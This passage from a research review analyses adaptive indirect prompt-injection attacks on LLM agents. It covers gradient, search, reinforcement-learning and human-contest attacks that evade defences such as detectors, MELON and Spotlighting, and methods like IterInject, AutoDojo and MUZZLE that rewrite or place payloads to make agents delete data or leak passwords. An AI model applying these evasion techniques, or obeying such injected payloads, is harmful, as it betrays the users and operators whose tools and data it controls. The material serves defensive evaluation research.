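The terms conflicted only mildly in these tests. The fine-tuned detector flagged 61 per cent of the original payloads for both agents. After optimisation, it flagged 1 per cent with Vicuna and 10 per cent with Llama. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the optimised payloads largely avoided detection, and that any further improvement would have to come from the attack term.

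Perplexity filtering was harder for GCG, the gradient-based method, to evade because GCG tends to produce gibberish. The filter flagged none of the ordinary payloads but caught 65 per cent of GCG's strings. Zhan and colleagues switched to a gradient-based version of AutoDAN, which builds its string from left to right and favours plausible text, and the detection rate fell to 1 per cent. To get past paraphrasing, they optimised one string against the agent and a second against the paraphraser, so that the first would survive the rewriting.

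Neither loss covers anything after the agent's first response. This matters for data theft, which takes two steps. With Vicuna, the adaptive attacks raised the average success rate of the first step from 48 to 90 per cent, but raised the second step's rate only from 64 to 75 per cent.

### Gradient feedback and behavioural feedback

Gradients help most when an attack is still failing. If a change of wording lowers the attack loss from 8 to 6, the probability that the agent produces the target opening rises about sevenfold, from about 0.03 per cent to 0.25 per cent. A white-box attacker sees this improvement immediately in the loss. An attacker who could only watch the agent would almost certainly see ten failures in ten runs with either wording, and would have no reason to keep the change.

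The attacker does this calculation on their own copies of the models. It involves no target queries, if a query means a complete run of the agent, and a deployed agent would receive nothing until the payload was finished. The search evaluates a huge number of candidates. Zhan and colleagues optimised most strings for 500 steps, and each string took about half an hour on one data-centre GPU.

Hou and colleagues' claim that defence-aware attacks depend on repeated feedback from the target agent is therefore only partly true. A white-box attacker can get that feedback from a copy of the agent, so in principle one query to the target could be enough. But the attacker needs the weights, the exact prompts and the user's request, and few outsiders would have all three, even for an agent built on open models. An attacker without the weights could optimise the payload on a different, open model and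 hope that it also works on the target, but Zhan and colleagues did not test this. They found, however, that strings optimised for one defence usually worked best against that defence, which suggests that the copy must be close to the target.

The attack loss is only a stand-in for the attacker's goal, so it can also miss real successes. The AutoDAN strings rarely produced the exact target opening, but the agent often opened with a slightly different sentence and still called the attacker's tool. When Zhan and colleagues counted these near matches, the share of outputs that hit the target rose to 62 per cent. Behavioural feedback avoids this problem because it counts any run in which the agent makes the malicious call as a success, however the reply began.

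Some black-box attacks use a signal between the two. A detector may output a confidence score as well as a verdict, and an attacker who can see the score can tell that a payload is getting closer to passing even while it is still blocked. Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack this score when they tested filters.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues describe every adaptive attack as a loop with four steps: propose some payloads, score them, select the best, and update the method for proposing new ones. They built four versions of the loop and chose one or two for each of the twelve defences.

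- The gradient-based version is GCG. They used it against only one defence and consider current gradient methods unreliable, since a small change in wording can have large and unpredictable effects on a model.
- In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacker model sends a payload, sees the defended system's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It goes through 32 such sessions for each test sample, which comes to 160 responses, and training adjusts its weights to favour what scored well.
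- The search version keeps a database of promising payloads. One LLM writes variations on them, and another scores the results and comments on them.
- The human version was an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The defences range from simple changes of prompt to fine-tuned models. The table gives the results of the automated attacks:

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the automated attack |
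|---|---|---|
| Changes the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% (search) |
| Changes the prompt | RPO | 98% (reinforcement learning), 96% (gradient) |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| Trains the model on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% (search) |
| Filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% (search) |
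| Filters inputs or outputs | PIGuard | 71% (search) |
| Relies on a secret check | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task (reinforcement learning) |
| Relies on a secret check | MELON | 95% (search) |

Nasr and colleagues tested only eight of the twelve defences on a tool-using agent, in AgentDojo. Of the other four, RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, while StruQ and Data Sentinel protect models that process text without tools. The headline figure also holds for the agent tests alone, where adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against seven of the eight defences. Static payloads had succeeded as rarely as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they tested each defence using the procedure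 from its original paper.

The payloads that got past the filters often contained nothing obviously hostile. They presented the attacker's action as a routine part of the user's task. A filter strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of legitimate text, and adding more filters did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters because they stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install.

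On a selection of defences and scenarios that both attacked, the search algorithm succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. A defence that survives an automated attack can therefore still have weaknesses that people would find. The contestants entered one payload at a time and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, which told them much more than whether the attack had succeeded. The scoring also rewarded short payloads, which gave people a reason to keep working on a challenge after they had solved it. The contest produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON, but these counts are hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

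### How strong an attacker should a defence face?

Few real attackers have these advantages. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a defence of the same name, distinguishes two attackers. The realistic one does not know the agent's design, its defence or the user's request, and cannot watch the agent run. The adaptive one knows all three and also sees how the defence reacts. The paper calls the adaptive attacker unlikely in practice and includes it as a stress test.

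The contest's perfect record means that at least one person out of more than 500 solved each challenge, which is weak evidence of what an attacker working alone could do. The developers of the next defence also cannot easily assemble the same crowd. If two defences survive different contests, nobody can tell which is stronger.

Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation should measure the strength of the defence, and that testing with a weak attacker only measures that attacker's limits. They follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They also apply this principle to computing power. Some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone could muster, but a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day is not secure in this sense.

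A single successful payload disproves the claim that a defence stops prompt injection, however unusual the search that found it. Others can check the result by running the payload again. The payload can also spread to attackers who could never have found it themselves.

A worst-case test is less informative about how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues state that they did not set out to study how hard each defence is to break. Two defences that both fail against 500 people may differ greatly in how many attempts a lone attacker needs. That number matters to an operator who can notice repeated failures and block the attacker.

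### Telling the attacker model how the defence works

A black-box attacker can use knowledge of a defence without gradients, by giving the attacker model a description of it. The clearest measurement of how much this helps comes from Nasr and colleagues' tests of MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If both runs lead to the same tool call, the call probably came from an instruction in the tool results, so MELON flags it.

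With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, the search attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time with no knowledge of MELON. By trial and error, it found payloads that took effect only in the real run. When the attacker model also had full knowledge of the paper and the code, it quickly found a way to exploit the difference between the two runs, and success rose to 95 per cent. Most of the attack's success therefore did not require knowledge of the defence. This result covers only one defence and one model, and such knowledge might matter more when the search has fewer queries to find the same exploit.

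Evaluation tools now offer this kind of knowledge as a standard option. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that turns ordinary tests of agents' usefulness into tests of indirect prompt injection. The toolkit produced 183 attacks from three benchmarks: AppWorld (personal assistants), VitaBench (customer service) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). For each attack, an attacker model revises a payload for up to twelve rounds in the style of PAIR.

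The attacker model in METAPI receives the user's request, the full trajectory of a run without an attack, the location of the payload and the tool call it must trigger. After the first round, it also receives a report on how close the last attempt came and any text in which the agent identified the payload as an injection. The evaluator can add a description of the defence, based on its published mechanism. If the defence is running during the search, the report can also include the passage the defence deleted, the call it blocked or a note that it ended the run.

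METAPI does not compare attacks with and without the description, and does not make clear whether the main results used it. The case studies follow a single payload across several defences, which is consistent with the attacker model having tuned its payloads on an undefended agent. The success rates are best read as the combined result of twelve rounds of revision and whatever the attacker model was told.

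Those rates are far lower than the ones Nasr and colleagues report. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both attacker and agent, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded in 50.0, 45.9 and 44.4 per cent of cases on the three benchmarks. Against five prompting and detection defences, success ranged from 20.0 to 43.5 per cent. Spotlighting let through 20.0 to 37.8 per cent of attacks, compared with more than 95 per cent in the earlier study, and MELON let through 25.9 to 35.4 per cent. The twelve-round limit probably explains part of the gap, but the tasks and models also differ. Success also depends on the attacker model. On AppWorld, without a defence, one GPT model reached only 29 per cent as the attacker because it refused to write payloads, while three others reached at least 50 per cent.

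The way METAPI counts success lowers the rates further. During the search, between 71 and 76 per cent of the attacks worked at least once on the undefended agent. The final test runs the agent from the beginning with the finished payload, and success dropped to between 44 and 50 per cent. Some of these runs never reached the text that held the payload. In others, the agent probably behaved differently the second time, so a success during the search may have been partly luck.

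In the test of AttriGuard by He and colleagues, the attacker has still more access. AttriGuard checks each tool call by asking the agent to decide again after an LLM has rewritten the tool results to remove commands, persuasive reasons and code-like formatting. The call goes ahead only if the agent makes an equivalent call the second time. In the adaptive test, which is based on the framework of Nasr and colleagues, the attacker knows this whole procedure, has a substantial query budget and sees the agent's inputs and outputs, including the defence's responses.

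AttriGuard stopped every static attack, but the adaptive attack on an agent built on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time. Other defences that had done well against static payloads let through between 29.5 and 82.0 per cent of adaptive attacks. The adaptive attacker gained both knowledge of the defence and repeated queries, so these figures can't separate the effects of the two. More information may not always help the attacker, since Ma and colleagues found that richer feedback about a defence could make an attack less effective.

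The low rate for AttriGuard is promising, but He and colleagues do not claim that the defence is provably robust. Their version of AgentDojo leaves out 62 of the 944 cases, either because the attack needs no tool call or because the user explicitly lets untrusted content decide what the agent does. The adaptive attack was also fully automated. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, human attackers succeeded in every scenario that both they and the search algorithm attempted, including those where the algorithm failed. The 6.6 per cent rate is therefore better read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

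## How do attacks use success and failure reports to rewrite the payload?

An attacker who knows nothing about a defence can still revise each payload after seeing what the last one did, which is called reinjection. The feedback may be only success or failure, or it may include the agent's reply and tool calls. An early method used this feedback only to choose which payload to vary next. Later methods also pass it to the attacker model, which tries to diagnose why the last attempt failed.

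### Choosing a payload without diagnosing the failure

*AgentVigil* (Zhun Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a search that keeps a pool of starting payloads, called seeds, and picks one to vary in each round. It picks by Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that balances options that have done well against options that have rarely been tried. The usual form of this technique scores each seed much as Wen and colleagues score their skills, by adding a bonus for rarely tried seeds to the average result. If the bonus has a weight of 1.414 (Wen and colleagues use 0.45), a seed that succeeded in three of its ten runs scores 0.99. A seed that failed in its only run scores 2.19, so the search picks it next. A search of only seven or ten rounds therefore spends much of its time on seeds it has rarely tried.

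An LLM then shortens, expands or rephrases the chosen seed, crosses it with another seed, or writes something similar. The result of a run affects which seed is chosen next, but not how the LLM rewrites it. The LLM makes the same kinds of change whether the agent never noticed the payload, noticed it and refused, or carried out half of the attacker's goal.

### Showing the attacker model the agent's reply

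The jailbreaking method TAP already used feedback more fully. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (David Hofer, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr, June 2026) adapts TAP and the gradient method GCG to AgentDojo. After each run, TAP's attacker model receives the agent's full reply, any tool calls and a score from 1 to 10. A judge model bases the score on how strongly the agent's first response suggests that it intends to carry out the attacker's goal.

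The search starts with three separate conversations with the attacker model, which writes three new payloads in each. The search then keeps the best eight, extends each in three ways, and continues for up to five levels, so a single search can test about 100 payloads. Hofer and colleagues dropped TAP's step of discarding off-topic prompts before they reach the target, because it did not help against agents.

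Hofer and colleagues took 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal, 20 from each AgentDojo setting. For every pair, they ran four independent searches and tested each resulting payload six times. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded in 44.6 per cent of these tests and GCG in 23.0 per cent. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded in 4.5 per cent. GCG could not run on GPT-5 because the model's weights are not public. For TAP, the comparison between small and frontier models relies on Qwen3-4B alone, because they found no server that supported tool calls for the other small model, Gemma3-4B.

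Results for GPT-5 varied somewhat between pairs. At least one of the four searches succeeded on about 14 per cent of the pairs, which suggests, given the average, that the payloads worked roughly a third of the time on those pairs and hardly ever on the rest. An attacker who can choose among many goals would look for the ones where payloads work more often.

Different kinds of payload worked on the two models. Against Qwen3-4B, a blunt claim of authority often succeeded at the first attempt, so there was no need to refine it. GPT-5 tended to ignore these payloads. The ones that influenced it looked like ordinary task content or presented the attacker's action as necessary for the user's request. GPT-5 also often asked a clarifying question before acting, which usually stopped the attack.

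GCG did worse even though it had access to the weights. One test suggests that the gradients helped little at this budget of 800 steps. In two of the four settings, GCG succeeded about 33 per cent of the time when it proposed word swaps at random, and about 25 per cent when gradients guided the swaps. Nasr and colleagues had also found gradient methods unreliable.

TAP's weak point was its judge, which recognised every real success but also gave high scores to many failures. Of the payloads it rated as successful, only 52 per cent worked on Qwen3-4B and 29 per cent on GPT-5. TAP stops once the average score passes a threshold, so a false positive can end the search with a payload that does not work. Hofer and colleagues expect that a better-calibrated judge would make the attack substantially stronger.

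The success rate also depended on which model wrote the payloads. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker, the rate fell from 44.6 to 36.6 per cent against Qwen3-4B and from 4.5 to 2.8 per cent against GPT-5. Some attacker models refused to write payloads, and occasionally one wrote a payload that included a warning to the target that the text was a prompt injection.

### IterInject's four labels

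*IterInject*, a method that Zixuan Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces the judge model with fixed rules. After each run, a program checks the agent's tool calls and reply, and assigns one of four labels:

- Success means that the agent carried out the attacker's whole action.
- Partial means that it did some of it, for example by retrieving private data without sending it out, or by calling a related but wrong tool.
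- Detected means that it did none of it, and that its reply contains words typical of a refusal or a warning.
- Ignored means that it did none of it and gave no such sign.

The program also writes a short explanation of the label. Rules like these take little compute and always give the same label for the same input, but a keyword can trigger the wrong one. If an agent apologises because it can't find a file, the rules could record that it detected an attack when it hadn't.

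Every seed in IterInject is a disguise, such as an error message or a configuration entry. The method joins the seed *d* to the attacker's instruction *a* to form the starting payload *p*<sub>0</sub>, and runs the agent. If the attack does not succeed, an attacker model writes the next payload:

$$p_{i+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_i,\ f_i,\ \mathcal{H}_i), \qquad \mathcal{H}_i = \{(p_0, f_0), \dots, (p_{i-1}, f_{i-1})\}$$

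Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the label and explanation for the latest payload, and *H<sub>i</sub>* is the full history of earlier payloads under this seed with their feedback. The attacker model can use the history to identify which changes made the results worse and which steps of the goal an earlier payload achieved. The history seems to matter most for data theft, where the agent has to complete two steps.

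The loop ends when the attack succeeds, when it has used all its runs, or when the best label has not improved for several runs in a row. On AgentDojo, Chen and colleagues allowed seven runs per seed and stopped after three without improvement, or after five if any payload had been labeled "detected" or better. A seed that the agent always ignores therefore uses three target queries, and a seed that stays at "detected" uses six. Stopping early frees queries for other seeds but may abandon one that needed a few more revisions.

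### How IterInject ranks its seeds

IterInject attacks one goal after another and learns which seeds to try first. To do this, it turns the labels into numbers: 0 for ignored, 1 for detected, 2 for partial and 3 for success. After finishing a goal, it adds each seed's average over its runs to that seed's total score:

$$S(d) \leftarrow S(d) + \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d} v(f_i)$$

where *N<sub>d</sub>* is the number of runs the seed received and *v* converts a label into its number. Suppose that a seed's four runs end in ignored, detected, partial and success. Its average is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 1.5. A seed that succeeds on its first run averages 3, so it ranks higher on the next goal. Chen and colleagues chose the average over the maximum because it rewards seeds that need few revisions.

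The average can also rank a failed seed above a successful one. A seed whose payloads reach "partial" on all six queries scores 2 and ranks above the seed that succeeded on its fourth run. The scale also assumes that "detected" is closer to success than "ignored". This is plausible if the agent overlooked the payload, but a refusal can also mean that the disguise has permanently failed.

IterInject gives each seed it did not try on a goal the average score of the seeds it did try, so untried seeds don't fall in the ranking just because they weren't tried. If the top seed succeeds at once and the search stops, every other seed also gains 3 points and the order stays the same. The order changes only when seeds score differently on the same goal. If one seed averages 0.5 and the next succeeds at once, the second gains 2.5 points more than the first, and each untried seed gains 1.75.

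After each batch of seeds, IterInject also writes a new seed, using a rule that picks the approach based on how the batch failed. If any payload reached "partial", an LLM combines the most promising pieces. If the agent mostly detected the payloads, the LLM hides the best one in more harmless text or switches to a different kind of disguise. If the agent mostly ignored them, the LLM makes the payload more persuasive or more prominent. The new seed joins the others with an average score and stays available for later goals. IterInject therefore also builds something like a strategy memory, though it stores disguises and scores instead of written lessons.

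### Results without a defence

Chen and colleagues tested IterInject on 510 AgentDojo cases and 248 InjecAgent cases. They compared it with each benchmark's static payloads and with AgentVigil, which they rebuilt from its paper because the code was not public. The table shows attack success rates in per cent:

| Target model | AgentDojo: static | AgentDojo: AgentVigil | AgentDojo: IterInject | InjecAgent: static | InjecAgent: AgentVigil | InjecAgent: IterInject |
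|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6 | 18.2 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 33.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1 | 23.1 | 26.5 | 2.0 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9 | 39.2 | 47.8 | 3.2 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3 | 29.0 | 32.4 | 3.6 | 53.6 | 64.5 |

IterInject beat the static payloads in every comparison. Against AgentVigil, it won five of eight comparisons, tied one and lost two. The losses were by about four cases on AgentDojo and about three on InjecAgent. AgentVigil was also better at completing data theft on two of the InjecAgent targets. Chen and colleagues suggest that AgentVigil's more varied mutations may suit multi-step attacks.

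On AgentDojo, IterInject also had a small lead in the share of runs in which the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task. It led with all four models. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its share was 28.8 per cent, compared with 16.5 per cent for AgentVigil. A user who gets the result they asked for has less reason to suspect an attack.

Most of IterInject's successes on AgentDojo came before any rewriting. Each search starts from one of the benchmark's own payloads, and the case counts as a success if that payload works. Of the 633 successes across the four models, 443 came from the starting payload and 190 from a revised one, after an average of 2.3 revisions. Rewriting added successes in about 9 per cent of the 2,040 tests. Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote the revisions, and a stronger model might have added more.

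The comparison with AgentVigil does not control for the number of target queries. Both methods had at most seven iterations on AgentDojo. AgentVigil made three mutations per iteration, for at most 21 payloads. IterInject's published algorithm allows seven runs for each of ten seeds, so it could use 70 target queries before counting any new seeds. Both stop at the first success, so we can't infer their average query use from these limits. Some of IterInject's lead may come from having more attempts. All the results also come from a single run of each experiment.

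Chen and colleagues also attacked a commercial coding agent running on MiniMax-M2.1, with nine attacker goals. IterInject fully succeeded on five and partly on three. A plain instruction and a payload disguised once without feedback each succeeded on one. The agent approved every tool call automatically, so no user could stop an attack. IterInject had far more attempts than the single-shot attacks, with 39 seeds per goal and up to ten runs per seed.

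In some of the five successes, the agent may have repeated text from the payload without performing the action. The program inspected the file system for three of the nine goals, and none of those three counted as a success. It judged the other six by matching text, and several of the published payloads that worked already contained the kind of output that would count.

### AutoDojo's single payload for many users

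IterInject requires access to the agent's reply and tool calls, and it tailors its payload to one case at a time. AutoDojo's attacker sees only the success count described earlier and doesn't know the user's request. So for each goal, it looks for one payload that works across all the user tasks that lead the agent to the same source.

Ma and colleagues start with a ranked list of existing payloads and their scores. The list includes AgentDojo's static payload and the output of two earlier attacks. TopicAttack (2025) has an LLM write a gradual transition from the surrounding subject to the attacker's instruction, and RLHammer (2025) fine-tunes an attacker model by reinforcement learning. AutoDojo then runs six iterations, each with three steps:

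1. In the diagnosis step, an attacker model reads the top five payloads and their scores. It separates those that sometimes worked from those that never did, suggests reasons for the difference, guesses what class of defence might be present and recommends a change.
2. In the generation step, the attacker model writes one new payload. It usually changes a single element of a leading payload, combines two that work, or fits one more closely to the surrounding document. If recent attempts with the same approach have stalled, it has to switch.
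3. In the scoring step, the agent runs on every user task that reads the source. The number of successes becomes the payload's score, and the payload joins the list.

Changing one element of the payload at a time, instead of rewriting everything at once, makes it easier to tell which change improved the score.

Testing six payloads can still require many target queries. AgentDojo's Slack setting has 21 user tasks, so if the agent reads the source in all of them, six iterations take 126 runs, plus the runs that score the starting payloads. The success counts are also noisy. Suppose one payload succeeds on 4 of 16 user tasks and another on 7, a difference of 19 percentage points. If the tasks behaved like independent trials, the standard error of that difference would be about 17 points, so the attacker model could easily base its diagnosis on a difference that arose by chance.

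The count also doesn't show which payload came closest when every payload scores zero. IterInject's "partial" label would separate an agent that retrieved the data from one that did nothing. Ma and colleagues instruct the attacker model to explore untried approaches in this case. They left out AgentDojo's office setting because agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's, so much of the budget would have been wasted on cases with no signal.

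Without a defence, AutoDojo often did worse than the static attack from which it started:

| Undefended target model | Static attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.8% |

AutoDojo can score below a static baseline partly because it must return a newly written payload, even if an existing one scored higher. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would keep the better payload, but they chose this rule to measure what the rewriting itself contributes. They also suggest that AutoDojo's subtler payloads are less effective than a blunt command when an agent readily follows commands. IterInject counts a case as broken when the original payload works, so its score cannot fall below its own static baseline, and its results measure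 something different from AutoDojo's.

### The comparison at a matched budget

Ma and colleagues also compared AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive attacks: TopicAttack, RLHammer, AgentVigil and PISmith (2026), which also trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning. Each attack had as many target runs as six AutoDojo iterations, including any runs used for training. TopicAttack normally uses no feedback, so they gave it a feedback loop like AutoDojo's and reported whichever version did better.

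On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the static payload succeeded 58.6 per cent of the time, AutoDojo 52.4 per cent, and the best of the four earlier attacks 23.1 per cent. An attack that learns from the target can do worse than a fixed one if it starts badly or has too few queries to improve. With a defence, AutoDojo beat all four earlier attacks in most of the tests.

The matched budget puts reinforcement learning at a disadvantage because that method spreads its feedback over many training runs. The budget was also smaller than any of the earlier attacks had used in their own papers. When Ma and colleagues gave RLHammer and PISmith their published training schedules, both improved against nearly every defence, PISmith by a large margin, though AutoDojo remained the strongest attack against eight defences. AutoDojo also started with payloads from two of its competitors. The comparison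 therefore shows that AutoDojo can improve on existing attacks with few queries, but not how well it would do without those payloads.

### Searching through a taxonomy

A search that keeps revising its best payload may never try a different kind. AutoPI, from Damianakis and Psounis, addresses this by working through PIATLAS, a published taxonomy of how payloads are written, with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each case, AutoPI can try a fixed seed, have an attacker model write one short payload for every sub-technique, and then revise those that failed. Before each revision, a judge model reads the transcript, picks a reason for the failure from a fixed list and adds one factual sentence. The judge may not suggest a fix, and the attacker model must keep to the same sub-technique. The seed and one pass through the taxonomy take up to 133 target queries, and three revisions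 of every failed payload raise the maximum to 529. A simpler version skips the taxonomy and revises only the seed, using up to 601 queries.

On AgentDojo with an undefended Qwen3.6-35B, the static seed succeeded in 10.4 per cent of cases. The simpler version of AutoPI, which revises only the seed, raised this to 68.2 per cent. The full search through the taxonomy reached 42.9 per cent, but its successes covered 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 20 for the simpler version. In 99 per cent of the simpler version's successes, the payload still used one of the seed's techniques. With the same amount of computation, the skill-learning attacker PIMiner succeeded in 57.3 per cent of cases, and Climbing the Hill, which trains its attacker model by reinforcement learning, in 84.1 per cent. On the three settings that AutoDojo supports, it succeeded in 62.2 per cent of cases, compared with 86.9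 per cent for AutoPI's simpler version, even though AutoDojo used about three times its share of the computation.

Local revision needs a good starting point. On IPIArena, the same seed failed in all 41 cases. Revising it succeeded in 12 cases and the full search in 14, with 529 queries each. Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted almost all the attacks. Of 97 AgentDojo cases, the seed succeeded in 4, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill in 5 each, and AutoPI in 6. The paper's claim that AutoPI has 20 to 50 per cent higher success against this model therefore amounts to one or two more cases.

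These methods differ greatly in what they observe and how often they run the agent, so their success rates can't be ranked across papers:

| Method | What the attacker model receives after a run | Upper limit on queries for one goal |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, adapted by Hofer and colleagues | Score from 1 to 10, reply and tool calls | About 100 payloads per search, in four searches |
| *IterInject*, on AgentDojo | One of four labels, an explanation and the reply | 7 per seed, with ten seeds and any new ones |
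| AutoDojo, from Ma and colleagues | Number of user tasks on which the payload succeeded | Six new payloads, each run on every user task for the source |
| AutoPI, from Damianakis and Psounis | Transcript extracts and, for revisions, the judge's diagnosis | 133 to 601 |

### What rewriting changes inside the model

Chen and colleagues also examined why revised payloads work, using 90 AgentDojo cases on one model, Qwen3.5-27B. The attack had succeeded in 28 of these cases, partly succeeded in 30 and failed in 32. They measured attention, the set of weights by which each layer of a language model draws on earlier parts of its input. At layer *l* and attention head *h* (one of several parallel units in a layer), they added up the weight that the last position of the input gave to the tokens of the payload:

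$$A_{l,h} = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{payload}} \alpha_{l,h,t}$$

Between layers 31 and 47 of the model's 64, successful payloads received more attention than failed ones, and the final version of a payload received more than the first. Because the measure is a sum, longer payloads tend to score higher whatever they contain, so part of the increase may reflect length.

A correlation of this kind does not show that attention causes the agent to obey. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal values and counted how often the malicious tool call appeared or disappeared:

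| Intervention | Cases that changed |
|---|---|
| Block attention to the payload in layers 31–47, successful attacks | 9 of 28 |
| Block it in layers 3–27, successful attacks | 4 of 28 |
| Block it in layers 51–63, successful attacks | 3 of 28 |
| Strongly reduce it in layers 31–47, successful attacks | 10 of 28 |
| Strongly increase it in layers 31–47, failed attacks | 15 of 32 |
| Strongly increase it in layers 31–47, partial successes | 12 of 30 |
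| Replace the final payload's internal state with the first one's | 1 of 28 |
| Replace the first payload's internal state with the final one's | 2 of 28 |

The results show that attention to the payload in these layers can affect what the agent does. Reducing that attention stopped some attacks, increasing it made some failed attacks succeed, and larger changes had larger effects.

They do not show that the layers control the outcome. Just over two thirds of the successful attacks still worked when the last position could not attend to the payload in those layers, so the information must also have reached the decision by other routes. More than half of the failed attacks still failed under the strongest increase, which multiplied the payload's weight relative to the rest of the input by about 22,000, far more than any change of wording is likely to achieve.

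The evidence that these layers are special is also thin. Chen and colleagues picked them because they showed the largest difference between success and failure in the same evaluation, which makes finding an effect in them more likely. Blocking them changed five more cases than blocking the early layers. If the two counts came from separate groups of 28 cases, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

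Chen and colleagues also propose that the model switches from refusing to complying once its attention to the payload passes a threshold. In support, they found that the model was confident about its next word in both successes and failures, but uncertain in partial cases. If the partial cases were close to a threshold, a small increase in attention should turn them into successes more easily than it does failures. But the smallest increase turned 5 of 32 failures into successes and only 1 of 30 partial cases.

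The two swaps of internal state changed very little, and Chen and colleagues conclude that revision works by redirecting attention, not by altering how the model represents the input. But they swapped the state at only one position, and the model could still read the original payload everywhere else, so the effect would probably have been small even if revision did alter the representation. Their counts also cover only the malicious call, so they do not show whether the agent could still complete the user's task when it attended less to the retrieved text.

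## How do attacks use the agent's recorded steps to decide where and what to inject?

A report of failure does not explain why an attack failed. The trajectory also shows which content the agent read, in what order, and at which step the run departed from the attacker's plan. For an injection to succeed, the agent must read the payload, adopt its goal and then complete that goal. The chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

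$$\Pr[\text{success}] = \Pr[\text{read}] \times \Pr[\text{adopt} \mid \text{read}] \times \Pr[\text{complete} \mid \text{adopt}]$$

If these probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the attack works 5 per cent of the time. Wording that made the agent always adopt the goal would raise this to 10 per cent. Moving the same payload to a place the agent always reads would raise it to 25 per cent. An attacker who sees only failures can't tell which change to make. IterInject's labels don't show this either, because "ignored" covers both an agent that never opened the page and one that read the payload and carried on with its task.

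### MUZZLE's three phases

*MUZZLE* describes a system that researchers at Northeastern University and Mozilla built to attack web agents, which operate a browser for the user. The system runs in The Zoo, a sandbox of imitation websites that return to the same state before each run. An operator supplies the user's task, the agent's login details and a list of attacker goals. The system then works in three phases without further input from the operator.

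In its first phase, reconnaissance, MUZZLE runs the agent on the harmless task while a network proxy records every request to the agent's language model and every response. One LLM condenses the record into steps, each with an action, a page element and a web address. Another LLM ranks the elements where an attacker could insert text, giving each a score from 0 to 1 based on how visible the element is to the agent, what privileges an attacker would need to edit it, and how much text it can hold before the site cuts it off. MUZZLE also runs the agent on each attacker goal as if it were an ordinary request, to learn which pages and forms the goal involves.

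In the second phase, MUZZLE writes a payload to fit the place it has chosen. A separate web agent, logged in as an ordinary user, puts a placeholder in the top-ranked element, and the target agent repeats the harmless task. MUZZLE finds the first model request that contains the placeholder, replaces the placeholder with a candidate payload, and sends that request directly to the language model. The candidate is promising if the model's next step departs from the user's task. Otherwise, the attacker model revises it as PAIR does, using the agent's real context. Testing a candidate this way takes one model call instead of a full run, but the attacker needs access to the agent's model.

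The third phase tests the finished payload in a full run. A judge model labels the result a success, a partial success (the agent adopted the goal but did not complete it) or a failure. The operator can also supply a factual check, such as whether a repository's page still exists, so the verdict does not depend only on the judge. If the attack does not fully succeed, the judge looks for the payload in the agent's input. If the full payload was there, MUZZLE writes a new one. If it was missing or cut short, MUZZLE moves to the next element on its list. The search ends when the attack succeeds or the list runs out.

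Only the full runs in the third phase count as target queries, because only they contain a payload. An attack that works the first time therefore uses one target query, but it also needs three earlier full runs: one on the harmless task, one on the attacker's goal and one with the placeholder.

### The 44 attacks

The researchers tested MUZZLE on four applications: Gitea (code hosting), Postmill (a forum), Classifieds (a marketplace) and Northwind (a business database). The attacker's goals included deleting a repository, posting a scam link and obtaining the user's password. In two scenarios, the attack had to start on one site and do its damage on another. MUZZLE found three such attacks. In two of them, text in a marketplace listing led the agent to log in to the database and delete a table of orders.

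The target agents used two frameworks. In BrowserUse, a single model plans and acts. In Agent-E, a planner passes each step to a second component that controls the browser. None of the agents had a dedicated defence against injection. Each combination of agent, task and goal received five searches:

| Target agent | Starting sites | Searches | Agent adopted the goal | Agent completed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
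| BrowserUse with GPT-4o | Gitea, Postmill, Classifieds | 55 | 43 | 18 |
| BrowserUse with GPT-4.1 | Postmill | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| BrowserUse with Qwen3-VL-32B | Postmill | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Agent-E with GPT-4o | Gitea | 15 | 9 | 7 |

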